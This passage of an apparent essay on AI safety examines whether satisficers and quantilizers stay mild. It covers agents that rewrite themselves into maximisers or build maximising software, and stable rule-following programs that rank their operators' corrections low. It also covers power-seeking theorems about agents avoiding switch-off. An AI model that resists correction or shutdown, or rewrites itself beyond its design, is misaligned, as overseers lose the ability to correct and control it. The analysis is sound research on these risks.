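Sally has this problem because she applies her threshold again at each decision. Before the toss, she needs 10 paperclips from a win to make up for getting only 8 from a loss. After she has won, she no longer has to make up for a loss, so 9 is enough for her.

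One reply is to cap her utility at 9 paperclips. A win is then worth 9 whether she takes 9 or 10, so both strategies average 8.5 and she has no reason to rewrite herself. This works because the cap applies to the paperclips she gets and not to their average, a difference shown by the two coin tosses for 9 and 20. But an agent that maximises capped utility is still a maximiser. Armstrong accepts this and says the remaining disagreement is only about words, since a satisficer that isn't already a maximiser tends to become one.

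Another reply is that a satisficer has no reason to switch if staying as it is would be good enough. If Sally's threshold were 8.5, she could remain a satisficer. Armstrong answers that switching would satisfy her too, and that an agent for which staying the same was always enough would never get anything done. The original reply shows that "want" in his title is too strong for many cases. But it doesn't make the trading program safe, because that program reached its 91% through indifference, without needing a reason to switch.

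Sally could also choose a whole strategy before the show and stick to it. She would then refuse the 9 without rewriting herself. Armstrong concludes that a satisficer that chooses this way would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. That is true when the threshold is 9, because only one strategy reaches it. With a threshold of 8.5, both strategies reach it, and Sally would still choose between them as a satisficer does.

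Adding more thresholds does not necessarily stop a satisficer from building a maximiser. An agent that wants enough of two things could build a maximiser for whichever is closer to falling short. A commenter replies that thresholds for hundreds of things people care about would make it harder for such a maximiser to neglect everything else. That may be right, but the protection would come from a better description of what people want rather than from satisficing.

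Adding an upper bound on expected utility does more to keep a satisficer from becoming a maximiser. In 2017 Armstrong himself included satisficers with both an upper and a lower bound among his counterexamples to the idea that agents of this sort generally become maximisers. Suppose an agent wants its expected number of paperclips to be between 9 and 11, and it could build a maximiser that would make 1,000. Building it would overshoot the range, so the agent has a reason not to. The upper bound doesn't stop Sally from maximising, since that gets her exactly 9, but a maximiser that can only gain one extra paperclip is not much of a danger.

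Like SatisfIA's aspirations, though, the ceiling limits only an average. If this agent builds the maximiser with a probability of 1% and otherwise does nothing, it expects 10 paperclips, which is well within its range. A doubly bounded satisficer won't turn itself into a powerful maximiser with certainty, but it might choose at random whether to do so.

### What a quantilizer would build

Supporters of quantilization claim that it avoids this problem because the 1/q limit also applies to the plan of becoming a maximiser. If traders would build a maximiser once in a million decisions, a 10% quantilizer based on their behaviour would do so at most once in 100,000. At one decision a day, the chance over a 250-day year is at most about 0.25%.

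This protection depends on how rarely the traders would hand over to a maximiser. If they would do so once in 1,000 decisions, and the plan ranks near the top, the quantilizer picks it 1% of the time. The chance that it picks the plan at least once within a year is then 92%, about the same as for the satisficer.

People also often build powerful tools. Suppose that 5% of the traders' plans involve writing software that searches for the most profitable trades, and that these are the most profitable plans. A 10% quantilizer writes such software half the time, and a 5% quantilizer always does. Taylor's limit still holds, so the expected harm is at most ten or twenty times, respectively, what the traders would cause by writing the same software. The traders' record is reassuring only if the software is the same, as it is when the base distribution covers finished programs, line by line. If the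 distribution instead covers instructions such as "write a program to find good trades", an agent that programs much better than the traders could follow the same instruction and produce something far more dangerous.

A quantilizer's rule doesn't make it prefer to build other quantilizers. It may well rank building a maximiser first, since a maximiser would score higher. If human programmers nearly always write software that looks for the best answer, a quantilizer that imitates them will usually do the same when it writes software. So a quantilizer stays mild only as long as the trusted source it imitates rarely hands decisions to other programs.

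People can also undermine a quantilizer by rerunning it until they get a plan they like. Suppose only 1% of the base distribution's plans are useful, and one in ten of those gives the program control of the firm's accounts. A plan drawn from the base distribution then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the program control. If the engineers discard useless plans and rerun the program until it produces a useful one, that chance rises to one in ten, even at q = 100%, because q doesn't account for the engineers' own selection.

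### Breaking a rule for the sake of the goal

An oblique program can be quite stable. The program that ranks plans by client service, without using projected profit, would give a low rank to turning itself into a profit maximiser, because a profit maximiser would fill clients' orders less well. This stability is good if client service is a safe target, but if it isn't, the program would rank the firm's attempt to correct it just as low.

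People are usually in a different position, because they remember the goal a rule is supposed to serve. Suppose a man has a rule against stealing only because thieves tend to go to prison, and he sees an open till with nobody around. If he checks the rule against his goal of staying out of prison, he may well decide to break it just this once, and he may decide the same the next time.

The utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued in 1956 against keeping to a generally beneficial rule when breaking it would do more good. He thought it was superstitious "rule-worship" for someone to keep the rule if they had worked out the consequences, trusted the calculation, and knew that breaking it would be better this time. He had no objection to rules of thumb for people who are short of time or likely to be biased.

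Smart's conditions are demanding, and the man at the till probably doesn't meet them. Suppose that when a theft looks safe to him, he is right 95% of the time and gains $100. The other 5% of the time he goes to prison, which is as bad for him as losing $50,000. Each theft that looks safe then leaves him about $2,400 worse off on average. If he knows this about himself, keeping the rule serves his goal, and he breaks it only if he overrates his own judgment.

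Parfit's stranded motorist is a harder case, because he isn't making a mistake. Once he is home, paying the driver is worse for him. Parfit replies that a theory can be self-effacing, meaning that, according to the theory itself, people should believe a different one. Under the self-interest theory, the motorist might have to come to believe that he has reason to keep promises even when doing so is worse for him. Parfit doesn't think this makes the theory false, since a true belief can be worse for someone to hold than a false one. But a man who has given up his original goal can't notice when his new belief stops serving it. If drivers lost the ability to read people's intentions, he would keep paying them even though it no longer benefited him.

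In 1984, Peter Railton described a compromise he called the sophisticated consequentialist. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, explains that this person doesn't normally consider whether his actions have the best consequences, but he wouldn't act for other reasons if doing so were incompatible with a life that met the consequentialist standard. For example, a husband might visit his wife simply because he loves her, without calculating the value of the visit, but he would change how he lived if he came to believe that his devotion did more harm than good.

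This answers Smart fairly well for habits that help throughout a life, but the timing of the review matters. The motorist will keep his honesty if he reviews it in the desert, but at his front door, with the driver waiting to be paid, he has every reason to give it up.

Sally and the motorist can each foresee that a later choice, which will seem sensible at the time, will spoil what they want now, so each has a reason to change before facing it. Sally stops settling for enough and becomes a maximiser. The motorist, who always did what was best for himself, becomes someone who keeps promises. Self-modification can therefore destroy mild optimization, but it can also turn a maximiser into an oblique agent.

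Fullhart's account of self-defeat helps explain the difference. Indirect self-defeat comes from *trying* to follow a theory. In direct self-defeat, people achieve the theory's aims less well by *successfully* following it. Fullhart's example of this is a Russian nobleman who is fervently left-wing at 20 and will be just as fervently right-wing at 60. At 20 he signs away $50,000 of his future inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he gives $50,000 to right-wing ones. Each gift best satisfies his preferences at the time, but the two cancel out, and at both ages he would prefer that neither gift were made.

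The usual answer to indirect self-defeat is to separate the criterion from the decision procedure, as Railton does and as oblique pursuit requires. Fullhart points out that this doesn't help with direct self-defeat, where people follow the criterion correctly and still do worse by it. Sally's case seems closer to the direct kind. She accepts the 9 because her rule requires it, not through bias, distraction or miscalculation, and accepting it puts her expected result below the threshold.

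Fullhart doesn't think self-defeat is enough to refute a theory. In his view, people deciding what to do should take their own later choices as given. If your parents offer you a car for finishing 1,000 chores, and you know you will give up partway through, you shouldn't start. But an agent that can rewrite itself can change what it will choose later. So even if Fullhart is right that a self-defeating rule can be a good theory, a designer can't rely on the agent to keep it.

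### What "tend to seek power" means

A satisficer might be dangerous even if it never rewrites itself. Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli prove a theorem about this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* and illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die at once, or go right and eventually reach either a cherry or an apple. Staying alive leaves two possible outcomes instead of one, which gives the player more power, meaning roughly the ability to do well by a wide range of possible goals.

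The theorem compares two sets of outcomes, A and B. It assumes that B contains n copies of A, meaning that n ways of swapping outcomes each turn A into a separate part of B and leave the other copies and the full set of options unchanged. In Pac-Man, A is death, B is the two fruits, and n is 2, since death can swap places with either fruit. The theorem also assumes that the agent's choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options.

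We can then take any utility function and list every way of reassigning its numbers to the outcomes. By the theorem, versions that make the agent more likely to choose from B than from A outnumber those that do the reverse by at least n to one. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 give six versions, and the table shows the counts for several decision rules. The first four rows follow the theorem, and the last uses a base distribution that the theorem doesn't cover.

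| Decision rule | Versions where survival is likelier | Versions where death is likelier | Ties | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 4 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Satisficer with a threshold of 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 67% |
| Quantilizer with equal base odds, q = 2/3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 67% |
| Random choice of outcome | 6 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| Quantilizer whose source picks death 90% of the time, q = 50% | 0 | 6 | 0 | 10% |

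The satisficer survives as often on average as the maximiser, so lowering the standard makes no difference on this measure. Even an agent that ignores its utility function and picks an outcome at random "tends to seek power" in this sense. The agent must pick outcomes at random, not individual actions, a difference the paper compares to that between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. "Tends" refers to a count of utility functions, not to a desire or drive inside the agent.

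For quantilizers, Turner and Tadepalli prove the result only when the base distribution gives every option the same probability. The last row of the table shows why this condition matters. Suppose we replace death with letting the operators switch the program off, and the trusted source is someone who agrees to this 90% of the time. A 50% quantilizer then agrees at least 80% of the time, whichever version of the utility function it has. The theorem therefore counts against satisficers much more than against quantilizers that imitate cautious people.

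The more general form of the theorem requires only that a decision rule be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from A to B. The paper suggests that better learning algorithms will usually be more retargetable. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an older algorithm couldn't leave the first room whatever its designers rewarded, so they couldn't redirect it to goals elsewhere.

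It is doubtful that any of this reveals much about a real agent. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues and thinks many of the same points apply to its successors. An agent that values being switched off more than anything else will switch itself off, even though most of the agents we would get by swapping its values around would stay on.

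Thorstad also imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If the network is big enough, the earlier theorem implies that entering Dreamland tends to be the best choice. So either we can make agents safe by teaching them about Dreamland, or counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do. This seems a strong objection to treating the counts as probabilities, because designers don't assign utilities by shuffling them. But it doesn't affect the comparison between maximisers and satisficers, because both face the same set of outcomes.

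Changing the target doesn't escape the theorem by itself. The theorem covers every utility function, so it applies to a program that maximises client service as much as to one that maximises profit. A designer who knows enough might pick one of the minority of targets that don't favour keeping options open.

The theorem doesn't apply to an oblique agent that follows the fixed rule "Always let the operators switch you off." The paper's example of a rule that isn't retargetable is one that always takes the same action, whatever the utilities are, and the switch-off rule has the same form. That is true only while the agent treats the rule as fixed. If the agent reviews the rule from time to time and keeps it only when keeping it has the higher expected utility, its choice depends on expected utilities again, and the theorem can apply to the review.
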